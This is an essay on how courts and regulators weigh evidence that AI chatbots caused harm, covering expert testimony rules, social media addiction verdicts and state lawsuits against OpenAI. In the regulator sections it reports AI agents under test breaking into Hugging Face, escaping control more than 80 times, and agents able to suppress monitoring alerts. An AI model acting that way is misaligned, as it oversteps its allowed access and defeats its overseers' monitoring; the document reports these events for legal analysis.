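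Researchers can sometimes learn about cause and effect from an event that changes many people's exposure at once. Facebook opened to US colleges gradually from 2004, so Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin could compare students at colleges that already had it with those at colleges that did not. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), they found that its arrival worsened an index of mental health by a small but detectable 0.085 standard deviations. By contrast, Bendectin's withdrawal in 1983 produced no evidence that the drug had caused harm, since birth defects did not become rarer afterwards.

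OpenAI has created several events of this kind. It released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 and withdrew it within days. It replaced GPT-4o that August, restored it for paying users almost immediately, and retired it in February 2026. Suppose that after the retirement, hospital visits for self-harm fell from 50 to 44 per 100,000 a month among people who had used GPT-4o, and from 40 to 39 among users of other models. The second group's fall of one is an estimate of how much the first group's rate would have fallen anyway, which leaves a fall of five due to the retirement.

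The calculation assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. It could also miss harm, because self-harm might rise after a harmful model is withdrawn. Some users were so attached to GPT-4o that losing it distressed them. People can also evade a withdrawal. When ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy for about a month in 2023, many Italians used software that hid their location.

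National statistics are too crude to detect harm from a brief event. About 540 people die by suicide in the United States in four days, and that number typically varies by about 23 by chance. If a fifth of the population used a bad update for four days and it raised their risk by a quarter, there would be about 27 extra deaths, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

To do better, researchers would need to know who used which model and what happened to them. The company has the usage data, and hospitals, insurers and death registries have the outcome data. A court or regulator could ask an independent body to link the two without showing either side the names, but users never agreed to this, and many would object.

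The company can also run experiments that outsiders can't. Developers often give a new version to a random group of users first and compare them with everyone else. After withdrawing the April 2025 update, OpenAI wrote that users had seemed to like it in such tests. A plaintiff could ask for the rate of self-harm flags in the two groups. To detect a rise from 0.15% to 0.18% of users a week, a company would need about 290,000 people in each group, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. A flag is not an injury, but the comparison would provide randomised evidence about the behaviour of people at risk.

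Population figures could be more useful to a government than to one family. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbots Raise Risks of Opioid-Style Litigation Over Suicides* (2026) notes that states and cities suing opioid companies often alleged public nuisance to avoid the evidentiary problems of product liability. An individual relying on a relative risk of 1.5 would lose under the doubling rule. But if a court accepted a city's nuisance claim, the city might use the same figure to seek a third of what it had spent on the exposed people's care.

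### The K.G.M. verdict against Meta and YouTube

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in a suit by a young woman known as K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child. The verdict is the closest precedent for a chatbot injury case because her depression, anxiety and body dysmorphia (distress over imagined or slight flaws in appearance) could all have had other causes.

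According to Bronstad's *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs' Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2025), Judge Carolyn Kuhl let 10 of the plaintiffs' 11 experts on general causation testify. In November 2025, the Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) refused to end K.G.M.'s case before trial. Kuhl relied on K.G.M.'s testimony that endless scrolling and autoplay had harmed her, and on the expert Dr Kara Bagot's opinion that such features can cause this type of harm. She agreed with Google that the causation issues were "undeniably complex" but left them to the jury, without requiring proof of a doubled risk.

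At trial, the experts were more definite about the cause of K.G.M.'s problems than the people who had treated her. California Insider's *Social Media Is Changing Children’s Brains, Expert Testifies in Trial* reports that Bagot compared YouTube to a machete that had cleared the way for other addictions. Victoria Burke, who had treated K.G.M. at 13, called social media a "contributing factor" but did not conclude whether it had directly caused her problems, according to Interaksyon's *Social media addiction trial takes new turn with therapist’s testimony* (2026). Daily Journal's *Therapist says social media not primary cause of teen's mental health issues* (2026) reports that a therapist who had treated her for years never concluded that Instagram or YouTube was the cause.

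Other evidence favored the companies. K.G.M.'s records described verbal and physical abuse at home, and no doctor had diagnosed her with a social media addiction. YouTube's lawyer cited data showing she had averaged about 29 minutes a day watching its videos over the past five years.

The therapists' records are weaker evidence for the companies than they seem. Burke had never assessed how much time K.G.M. spent online, and social media addiction was not in the diagnostic manual US clinicians use. K.G.M. testified that she hadn't raised the subject because she feared being told to give up the platforms, according to Fortune (2026). The average viewing time is harder to dismiss, though it covers recent years and she started using YouTube at six.

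Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Pivot in Addiction Trial to Accuser’s History* reports that Meta told the public the jury's only task was to decide whether K.G.M.'s struggles would have existed without Instagram. But K.G.M. could also win by showing that the platforms' design was a substantial factor in making existing problems worse. Defendants are generally liable for the harm they cause even if the injured person was already vulnerable, so a difficult childhood isn't a defence if the product did further damage.

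Internal documents helped K.G.M. answer the argument about her home life. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, who had also represented Ernst's widow, pointed to an internal Meta study in which teenagers in difficult circumstances were more likely to say they used Instagram habitually or unintentionally. The study allowed him to argue that Meta had reason to take particular care with users like K.G.M., though it doesn't prove that Instagram harmed the teenagers in the study.

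The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. On June 9, 2026, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a statement by lawyers on K.G.M.'s side, quotes her finding that the evidence was "sufficient" to show that Instagram's design was a substantial factor. She also found substantial evidence that Meta had consciously disregarded the safety of minors, which supported the punitive damages. Judges give juries considerable latitude when ruling on such motions, so her order doesn't settle the scientific question.

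Both companies have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The second plaintiff due for trial settled with the other companies, then dropped his claims against Meta without payment, according to Daily Journal. In August Kuhl let further claims against Meta proceed, citing expert evidence that its platforms can and do cause the alleged harms, according to MLex's *Meta denied judgment against claims in California social media addiction case* (2026).

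Chatbot plaintiffs may find one part of causation easier to prove. K.G.M. had to separate the effects of Instagram's design from those of other users' posts, because federal law protects platforms from liability for the posts. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* argues that this defence is likely to be weaker for chatbots, because a chatbot generates its own replies. But chatbot experts don't have the well over a decade of research that the social media experts could draw on.

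### Suicide as an intervening act

A family that proves a chatbot contributed to a suicide may still lose because of an old rule that treats suicide as a new and independent cause of death. A 1930 Washington State decision held that a wrongdoer is responsible for a suicide only if the person acted in delirium or on an uncontrollable impulse caused by the original injury. A California appeals court adopted a similar rule for negligence in 1960. Medical evidence about the person's state of mind could satisfy these rules, but evidence that a chatbot made things worse would not be nearly enough.

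Washington's highest court moved away from this approach in February 2026. Four people aged between 17 and 27 killed themselves with a toxic chemical they had bought on Amazon. Their families allege that Amazon had known of such deaths since 2018 and that its website recommended other products that would help someone attempting suicide. Justice Whitener (2026), in *Scott v. Amazon.com, Inc*, held that suicide does not automatically break the chain of causation. She relied partly on an earlier case in which a hospital knew that a patient was suicidal. The hospital had a duty to protect the patient because of that danger, so it could not use the suicide as an excuse.

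The reasoning fits the allegations in *Raine* well, because the family says OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of Adam's messages. It fits less well if a user hid his intentions. OpenAI can also argue that a chatbot company doesn't have a hospital's control over a patient, and a California court doesn't have to follow Washington's. The Washington court decided *Scott* on the complaint alone, so the families still have to prove that Amazon's conduct caused the deaths.

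OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of its users show signs of suicidal planning could matter more to foreseeability than to general causation. It doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, but it is equivalent to more than a million people a week, and after publishing it OpenAI can hardly claim that a user's suicide was unforeseeable. For deaths before October 2025, including Adam's, the families would need to find out when OpenAI first had such numbers.

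## Expert testimony and whether courts admit it

Jurors can read a chatbot's answer about ibuprofen, but most can't judge whether a 12% failure rate suggests a defect, or what a relative risk of 1.82 means for one woman's kidneys. Rule 701 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars ordinary witnesses from giving opinions that depend on scientific or technical knowledge, so nearly all the evidence from outside tests, population studies and training data reaches a jury through an expert. If the judge excludes the expert, the plaintiff may have too little evidence left to survive summary judgment.

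### The experts an injury case needs

Lawyers who defend companies expect these cases to depend heavily on experts. A plaintiff has to show that a specific feature of an AI system caused a specific harm, according to Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026). Few people could cover every step of that argument, so the woman in the ibuprofen case would probably need four experts:

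| Field | What the expert would try to show | What the company would probably answer |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | The version she used repeatedly gives the dangerous answer | The expert tested a different version or used unnatural prompts |
| Statistics | The failure rate is too high to be chance | The prompts don't represent what users ask |
| Medicine | Ibuprofen can injure people on her tablets, and it injured her | Dehydration or an older disease damaged her kidneys |
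| Product design | The company could have added a warning that people would follow | She would have ignored the warning |

A suicide case would need a psychiatrist, and probably an epidemiologist to address general causation. Lacking an expert in any necessary field can defeat the claim. Mark Walters lost his defamation suit against OpenAI partly because he did not rebut the company's expert on how it tries to prevent errors.

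### Rule 702, Daubert, Frye and Sargon

In federal court, Rule 702 sets the conditions for expert testimony. The witness must have relevant knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The party calling the witness must also show that the testimony will help the jury, that it rests on sufficient facts or data and reliable methods, and that the expert applied those methods reliably to the case.

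Since December 2023, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 has said that the party offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets each of the rule's four requirements. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had been treating the requirements as questions of weight, which are for the jury. A judge who doubted that an expert had enough data might let the jury hear the opinion anyway and leave the problem to cross-examination. Now the judge must decide whether the data are sufficient before the jury can hear the opinion.

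In *Daubert*, the Bendectin case of 1993, the Supreme Court listed five questions that judges can ask about an expert's method: whether other people can test it and anyone has, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its error rate is, whether standards control how experts use it, and whether specialists generally accept it. An expert doesn't have to do well on all five. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), a case about a burst tyre, the court extended this scrutiny to engineers and other technical experts and said that judges can adapt the questions to the subject.

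New York, Illinois and some other states still use the test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a court rejected the results of an early lie detector because specialists had not generally accepted the method. Established statistical methods pass this test more easily than a new technique for examining a neural network, even if the new technique works better.

California's rule, from *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), matters most for the ChatGPT injury suits because so many of them are in San Francisco's state court. Sargon, a small dental implant company, had made about $100,000 in a year. Its expert compared it with the leaders of its industry and estimated that the university's breach of contract had cost it between $200 million and more than $1 billion in profits. The California Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude his testimony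 as speculation.

Under *Sargon*, the judge must check whether experts can reasonably rely on the material behind the testimony and whether that material supports the expert's conclusion. Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025) compares this to *Daubert*. California also applies a version of *Frye* to new scientific techniques.

The formal test doesn't always determine the outcome. Cen and colleagues point out that the California and New Jersey courts disagreed about access to TrueAllele's source code even though both applied standards based on *Frye*.

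Judges can also consult the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*. Its fourth edition, published at the end of 2025, has chapters on AI and computer science, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). The 2011 edition had neither. The AI chapter should help judges who have never dealt with training data or neural networks, but it is guidance and doesn't change Rule 702's requirements. The chapters on statistics, epidemiology, engineering and medical testimony may matter just as much in an AI injury case.

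### A black-box test under the Daubert factors

Suppose the expert in the ibuprofen case sends 50 wordings of the woman's question to a dated version of the model, 20 times each. Two pharmacists mark 120 of the 1,000 replies as harmful, and the expert reports a failure rate of 12%.

While the model remains available, the company or another expert can check this result by sending the same prompts and counting again. Once the company has withdrawn the model, only the company can repeat the test. It may then object that nobody can check the 12%, but that objection is weak if it has kept the weights and chosen not to repeat the test. An expert who could test only a newer model has a more serious problem, because the newer model's failure rate doesn't establish how the earlier version behaved.

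Private prompts can also make the figure unreliable. If the woman's lawyers tried 300 wordings and gave the expert the 50 that worked best, the 12% largely reflects their selection. The lawyers may be able to keep the other 250 secret as work product, like the plaintiffs in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*. But the company can still argue that an opinion based on a selected sample doesn't rest on sufficient data, as Rule 702 requires.

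Almost any report written for a lawsuit is weak on peer review, because no journal will have examined it, but the expert can cite published research that used the same method. It also helps if the expert used the method before the lawsuit began. When *Daubert* returned to the appeals court, Judge Kozinski gave particular weight to whether experts had done their research independently of litigation.

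The error rate is harder to establish than it looks. A confidence interval accounts for chance variation between runs but not for mistakes by the pharmacists. If they wrongly mark a share *f* of the safe replies as harmful, and miss a share *m* of the harmful ones, then

true failure rate = (observed rate − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*)

Suppose *f* is 2% and *m* is 10%. An observed rate of 12% corresponds to a true rate of about 11.4%, so the grading mistakes change the result little. But an observed rate of 3% would correspond to a true rate of only 1.1%, and about two-thirds of the replies marked as harmful would be safe. The expert can estimate *f* and *m* by having the pharmacists grade a set of replies that a separate panel has already classified.

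Even then, nobody would know how often this kind of test wrongly labels a reasonably safe chatbot defective, because no accepted failure rate separates a safe product from a defective one. Running the same prompts on competing models would at least show whether a 12% failure rate is unusual.

There is also no generally accepted standard for how many prompt wordings to use, how to choose them or who should grade the replies. The expert can partly make up for this by writing a protocol before the test and following it.

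The report is probably strongest on general acceptance. AI developers routinely send a model many prompts, count the bad replies, and publish the results in their safety reports. A company that relies on such tests to show its model is safe will find it hard to call the method unscientific when a plaintiff uses it.

A judge could therefore reasonably admit a narrow opinion, for example that this version of the chatbot gave a harmful reply in about 12% of runs on these wordings. The expert would have much weaker support for telling the jury that the chatbot endangers patients generally, or that its answer made the woman take the pills. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data.

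### Rulings in the social media cases

The social media litigation is the best guide to how judges may treat causation experts in chatbot cases. In September 2025, Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who presided over the K.G.M. trial in California, excluded only one of the plaintiffs' 11 experts on general causation. The companies had accused the experts of "over-extrapolating from the data" and of cherry-picking studies. Kuhl found their methods reliable and said the companies could cross-examine them, Bronstad reports.

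Many of the studies were correlational and looked at social media use without regard to what the children had seen. Their disregard for content helped the plaintiffs, because Kuhl had ruled that the companies could be liable for the design of their platforms but not for allowing particular content. She also let the experts discuss internal company documents, and rejected an argument that the platforms' features differed too much for researchers to study them together. Chatbot plaintiffs may need that last ruling if their experts rely on research about several companies' models.

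The expert Kuhl excluded was a clinical psychologist in Denmark who specialised in adolescents. She had not done research or explained her method, and Kuhl wrote that her opinion went beyond the expertise needed to diagnose a patient and explain that patient's injury. By the same reasoning, a psychiatrist who has treated several people with delusions about chatbots might testify about one of them, but would need more than clinical experience to testify that chatbots cause delusions in general.

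Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal social media cases, has also let important experts for the plaintiffs testify. In February 2026 she refused to block six experts from testifying about the disruption and costs that social media allegedly caused school districts, according to Law360's *In re* case page. In July she denied Meta's request to exclude a damages expert for 29 states, Law360 reports.

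Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that on March 30, 2026, a federal judge barred Meta, Snapchat, YouTube and TikTok from presenting expert testimony that social media isn't harmful for children at the first federal trial. A chatbot developer whose expert testifies that its product is safe will likewise have to support that opinion. Pointing to weaknesses in the plaintiffs' studies would not be enough, since a lack of good evidence of harm isn't evidence of safety.

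These rulings don't guarantee the same success for chatbot plaintiffs, whose experts have far fewer studies to cite. No chatbot injury suit appears to have reached a comparable ruling yet. The law firm Arnold & Porter predicts that such suits may survive early motions and then depend on whether the judge admits the experts and whether each plaintiff can prove individual causation. The firm has an interest in that outcome, but the Bendectin and Vioxx litigation is good reason to expect it.

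### Experts who used AI in their own work

Experts who use AI can make their testimony easier for the other side to attack. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, the music publishers and Anthropic disagreed about how many of Claude's conversations the company should hand over. Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, filed a declaration in April 2025 that cited an academic article to support her view on sample size. The publishers' lawyer told the court that the article didn't exist.

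The article existed, and the citation gave the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors. Anthropic's lawyers at Latham & Watkins said they had used Claude to format the citation and had missed the errors it introduced. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen struck the paragraph that relied on the article and wrote that the mistake undermined the credibility of the whole declaration. Chen's statistical argument may have been sound, but a judge who can't easily check the statistics has to rely partly on whether the expert seems careful.

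A federal judge in Minnesota had been stricter that January, excluding an entire declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation, because it cited nonexistent articles that GPT-4o had generated. He had filed it in support of a state law against election deepfakes.

An expert who uses AI for the analysis itself risks having the court reject that analysis. In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 trust dispute in New York, an expert used Microsoft Copilot to check his calculation of damages. He couldn't remember his prompt, name Copilot's sources or explain how it worked. When the court entered one prompt several times, it got a different figure each time. The court found no evidence that Copilot was reliable and rejected the expert's calculations.

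In *Jackson v. NuVasive*, a federal court in Delaware excluded a damages expert who had used two commercial tools to value patents. According to an article reproduced by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, he couldn't explain how one tool calculated its scores. He understood the other, which its maker promoted as AI-powered, but gave all its input factors equal weight without explaining how they related to a patent's value. An expert who understands a tool can therefore still be excluded for failing to justify using it for the question in the case.

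Both rulings matter for outside tests because an expert with 50,000 replies to grade will probably use a language model for some of them. The expert should use a fixed version of the grading model, save the prompts and every result, and check a random sample of the model's grades against grades from people. Otherwise the company can argue that the expert used one unexplained AI system to grade another.

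Jurors may distrust an expert's use of AI even if the judge allows the testimony. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes a multimillion-dollar case from 2026 in which an expert used ChatGPT to help create his report.

### Company studies, cost and secrecy

A company can answer an outside test with its own validation studies. These deserve some weight, since its staff know the system best, but the company chooses what to test and publish. In the New Jersey dispute over TrueAllele, the court noted that the program's creator had written six of the seven peer-reviewed validation studies before it, as Cen and colleagues recount. Peer reviewers can check a study's reasoning but usually can't rerun a secret program.

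A sound company study may be a poor guide to one plaintiff's case. Suppose a company asks its chatbot 5,000 questions about medicines and 99% of the answers are safe. If 40 of the questions involve taking ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets, the chatbot could answer 30 of them (75%) unsafely and still score 99% overall. The plaintiff's expert should ask for the results on questions like hers before arguing about the overall rate.

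Finding that expert may be difficult. Cen and colleagues write that AI expertise is increasingly concentrated in the companies and that independent experts are becoming scarce. People who have trained frontier models often have confidentiality agreements with a developer or own its shares. Academics may depend on the same companies for research funding or access to models. These ties limit the choice of witnesses, and the other side can raise them in cross-examination, though they don't disqualify a witness.

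Expert fees can make a case too expensive to bring even when the evidence is good. If each of the woman's four experts spends 150 hours on it at $500 an hour, the bill is $300,000, not including computing costs. A lawyer who is paid only if she wins may decline the case. Coordinated suits can reduce the expense for each plaintiff. If 13 plaintiffs shared three of the experts and each hired their own doctor, the cost would be about $92,000 per plaintiff. But this would help the woman only if other people had similar claims.

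Protective orders further narrow the choice of expert. They often require a plaintiff to identify the expert and disclose the expert's recent employers and clients before the expert sees secret material, so that the company can object. A company can fairly object to someone who advises a competitor, but a specialist who knows enough to examine a frontier model is likely to have worked for a competitor.

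Experts can't publish what they find under these orders, which protect trade secrets, so the work can be unattractive to academics, whose careers depend on publication. Other scientists can't review the findings either, which can weaken the expert's testimony on peer review, one of the *Daubert* factors. The plaintiff can at least point out that the company asked for the secrecy.

### Proposed Rule 707

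Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on AI, but it doesn't clearly apply when a party offers the AI's output without an expert. Furman gives the example of a witness who ran a facial recognition program without knowing how it works. In May 2025 the federal judiciary's evidence committee voted 8–1 to publish a proposed Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's four requirements to output offered without an expert. The Justice Department dissented, and later argued that existing rules were enough, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

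The committee rewrote the proposal in May 2026 after public comments. The new draft covers only AI, whereas the original covered all "machine-generated evidence" except the output of simple instruments such as thermometers. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, though in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The other side would also get notice before trial.

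The draft's explanatory note would help outsiders when a company offers its own AI's output as evidence. Suppose a developer runs a classifier over its logs, finds few dangerous replies, and presents the count through an employee who can't explain the classifier. Under the note, judges would consider whether the opposing party and independent evaluators have access to the system, and whether anyone can reproduce the output. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the output unless an expert can show by other means, such as validation studies, that the system's error rate is low.

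The rule probably wouldn't affect the woman's transcript, because she offers the chatbot's reply to show what it told her, not as an expert opinion about ibuprofen. The self-harm scores in *Raine* are less clear-cut. A family could use such scores to show what the company's software detected at the time, but using them to prove that a message was in fact suicidal would be much closer to offering expert opinion. The rule wouldn't bind the California court in that case, but the same distinction could arise in a federal suit.

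The draft would not cover deepfakes or other items whose owners deny that AI produced them. The committee is working on a separate rule for those, 901(c). Under that rule, the party challenging an item would first have to present evidence of fabrication, and the party offering it would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. A developer that suspected a user of forging a transcript with AI would therefore need to present evidence of the forgery.

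Plaintiffs' lawyers have reasons both to welcome and to oppose Rule 707. Their national association warned that the original version could cover location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit. Other commenters thought that requiring technical experts would create an "uneven playing field" for parties with little money. Some feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this," according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She seems right, because the rule would add a requirement where no clear one exists now.

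No version is close to taking effect. The committee decided in May 2026 not to seek another round of public comment yet, and the revised draft can't go forward without one. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible effective date more than three years away. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether it needs either draft, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

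In *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, Solum (2026) recommends law professor Jeffrey Bellin's alternative, which is to extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI. The committee had considered hearsay a poor fit because the usual remedy is to cross-examine the speaker, which nobody can do with an AI system. Bellin answers that the hearsay rules already include a well-developed way to separate statements courts should admit from those they should exclude.

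His proposal wouldn't exclude the woman's transcript either, but it could stop a plaintiff from presenting as fact a chatbot's explanation of why its developer had removed a safeguard.

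## Evidence gathered by regulators and independent auditors

A state attorney general can demand a company's records before suing, whereas a private plaintiff usually has to wait for discovery. Independent auditors have no such power, but a company may choose to show them material that no court has ordered it to produce.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. State officials subpoenaed OpenAI that year, and the company let outside researchers study the agents' records.

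### Powers to demand records before a lawsuit

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can send a company a civil investigative demand, which requires it to hand over documents, answer written questions or give testimony. The FTC needs only reason to believe that the company has relevant information. If the company refuses, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce the demand. In 2023 the FTC used one to ask OpenAI about, among other things, complaints that ChatGPT had made false or harmful statements about people.

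The FTC can also order companies to file reports for a general study, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. The answers could help a family suing over a chatbot, but the commission can't publish trade secrets, and its study reports usually combine the companies' answers. Its last big study of social media companies also took almost four years, longer than the two years an injured Californian normally has to sue.

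States have similar powers under their own consumer protection laws. In June 2026 a coalition of 42 states demanded OpenAI's records on advertising, user engagement, health data and the treatment of minors and older people, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it would respond "constructively".

The Hugging Face break-in prompted more demands. On August 3 the Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) wrote to Sam Altman that OpenAI had let an experimental model loose without reasonable controls. Later that month the Alabama Attorney General, one of the fifteen, issued *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026). Its 16 requests cover every document about the break-in, the testing that led to it, and all similar incidents. OpenAI must also preserve relevant documents, account for any that no longer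 exist, list those it withholds as privileged, and return an affidavit of compliance.

A judge in a private suit would probably narrow requests this broad, and OpenAI can ask a court to narrow these. The most useful request may be for the names of all staff who raised concerns about the safety of model testing. Those people could testify about what managers knew, and an outsider would not otherwise know who they are.

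| | Private plaintiff | State attorney general | Invited auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest access | Usually after a motion to dismiss | Before filing a suit | When the company agrees |
| Who sets the scope | The judge | The state, unless a court narrows it | The company and the auditor |
| If the company refuses | Ask the judge to compel it | Ask a court to enforce the subpoena | No remedy |
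| Limits on publication | Protective order | Confidentiality laws | Whatever the company negotiated |

### Florida's suit

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026. The suit has ten counts and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state's lawyers claim personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and allege everything else on information and belief.

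They cite OpenAI's web pages, advertisements and LinkedIn posts, including posts that encourage people to use ChatGPT to manage their health care, to show that the company presented it as safe and reliable. As evidence of the company's intentions, they cite press reports of Greg Brockman's diary and a New Yorker article based on more than a hundred interviews.

The lawyers begin with other people's research to show that ChatGPT is unreliable. They say an international study by public broadcasters found errors in about 45% of chatbots' answers about the news. That study covered several chatbots, so 45% isn't ChatGPT's own rate. The figure also includes serious sourcing problems, such as missing attribution, and the broadcasters found major inaccuracies in only 20% of answers. The lawyers also quote conspiracy theories from a review of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. These conversations are good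 evidence that ChatGPT can produce such replies but poor evidence of how often it does, because users had chosen to make them public. A state with investigators and a budget could have measured ChatGPT's failure rate itself.

Relying on public sources is less of a handicap here than in an injury suit. If the claim is that OpenAI deceived consumers, its advertisements are the alleged wrongdoing, and anyone can read them without a court order. Florida will need internal records to prove what OpenAI knew when it published the advertisements.

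Florida also had some evidence that isn't public. It had opened a criminal investigation after prosecutors reviewed the Florida State University gunman's ChatGPT logs, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). A victim's family would normally have to wait for discovery to see such logs.

### The eight coordinated suits

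On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The states share lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight complaints therefore shouldn't count as eight separate investigations that reached the same conclusion.

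The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. In Bernard and Hendrix's account, the states contrast the company's promises with its conduct. For example, OpenAI pledged a larger share of its computing power to safety research but did not deliver it. The states also rely on whistleblowers and on OpenAI's admissions after the Hugging Face break-in. Whistleblowers' testimony about what they saw could become the strongest part of the case, but a press interview with one would usually be hearsay at trial.

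The states also allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). If the woman in the ibuprofen case lived in one of the eight states, that state's lawyers might ask OpenAI for every complaint about drug interactions. She could suggest this but couldn't require it.

States can also lack money and expertise. In an April 2026 letter, *Retention of Special Counsel*, the Iowa Attorney General's office asked permission to hire a private law firm to investigate OpenAI on a contingent fee, so the firm's pay would depend on what the state recovers. This arrangement lets a small office pursue a very rich company, but the company can then argue that the firm's financial interest shaped the case.

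### California's suit

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face break-in. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also pleads its facts on information and belief, but the state obtained one important fact by investigating. The complaint says OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

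Outsiders could not have found the larger number through testing. If both figures use the same definition, OpenAI had left about two-thirds of the incidents out of its public disclosures. But "loss of control" could mean anything from a trivial breach of a test's rules to an attack on another company, and the 27 may have been the serious ones. California would need the incident reports themselves to rule that out.

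California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders. The state served a subpoena on September 30 and sued less than seven weeks later, though it could have asked a court to enforce the subpoena instead. As a plaintiff, it can now use ordinary discovery, but OpenAI can raise the same objections about burden and secrecy that it raises against other litigants.

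OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman said it had published detailed technical and independent reports and had engaged constructively with the attorney general, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The state uses some of OpenAI's own publications against it, including the company's disclosure in October that agents deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts.

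### Why consumer protection claims need less proof of causation

California's Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general seek penalties for statements that are likely to deceive the public. The state doesn't have to prove that any particular person believed the statements or suffered an injury. California used this law and a related one on false advertising to win penalties from Johnson & Johnson for misleading doctors and patients about the risks of its pelvic mesh implants. In 2022, an appeals court upheld about $302 million of the penalties, at $1,250 for each misleading communication.

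A private person who sues under the same law must have lost money or property because of the violation. The woman in the ibuprofen case could perhaps recover her subscription fee, but to recover for her kidney injury she would need to bring a negligence or product liability claim, which requires the usual proof of causation. Florida must also prove causation for part of its suit, because it added negligence and strict liability counts to its consumer protection claim.

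A state still has to prove that the company's statements were misleading. OpenAI can call its statement that safety is "core to our mission" puffery, meaning promotional talk too vague for a reasonable customer to treat as a factual promise. California also alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. That assurance is specific enough that internal records could prove it false.

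### Powers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act gives officials rights of access that US regulators mostly lack. Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. If those aren't enough to judge whether the developer has complied with the Act, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

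The Commission has had these enforcement powers since August 2, 2026, but no Article 92 evaluation appears to be public yet. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. GPT-4o, the subject of most of the US product liability suits, is one of those older models, so the act is unlikely to produce much evidence about it.

For high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, national market surveillance authorities are entitled to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data. They can get source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have tried other checks first. This access would help a European applicant in Derek Mobley's position, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the rules for such tools from August 2026 to December 2027, so the authorities have little to enforce until then. A general chatbot that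 answers a question about ibuprofen would probably not count as high-risk.

The Commission has made more use of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In January 2026 it ordered the social network X to keep internal documents about its chatbot Grok, and later that month it opened a formal investigation into Grok's use on the platform. The act also lets outside researchers collect public data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have also been able to apply for data that isn't public.

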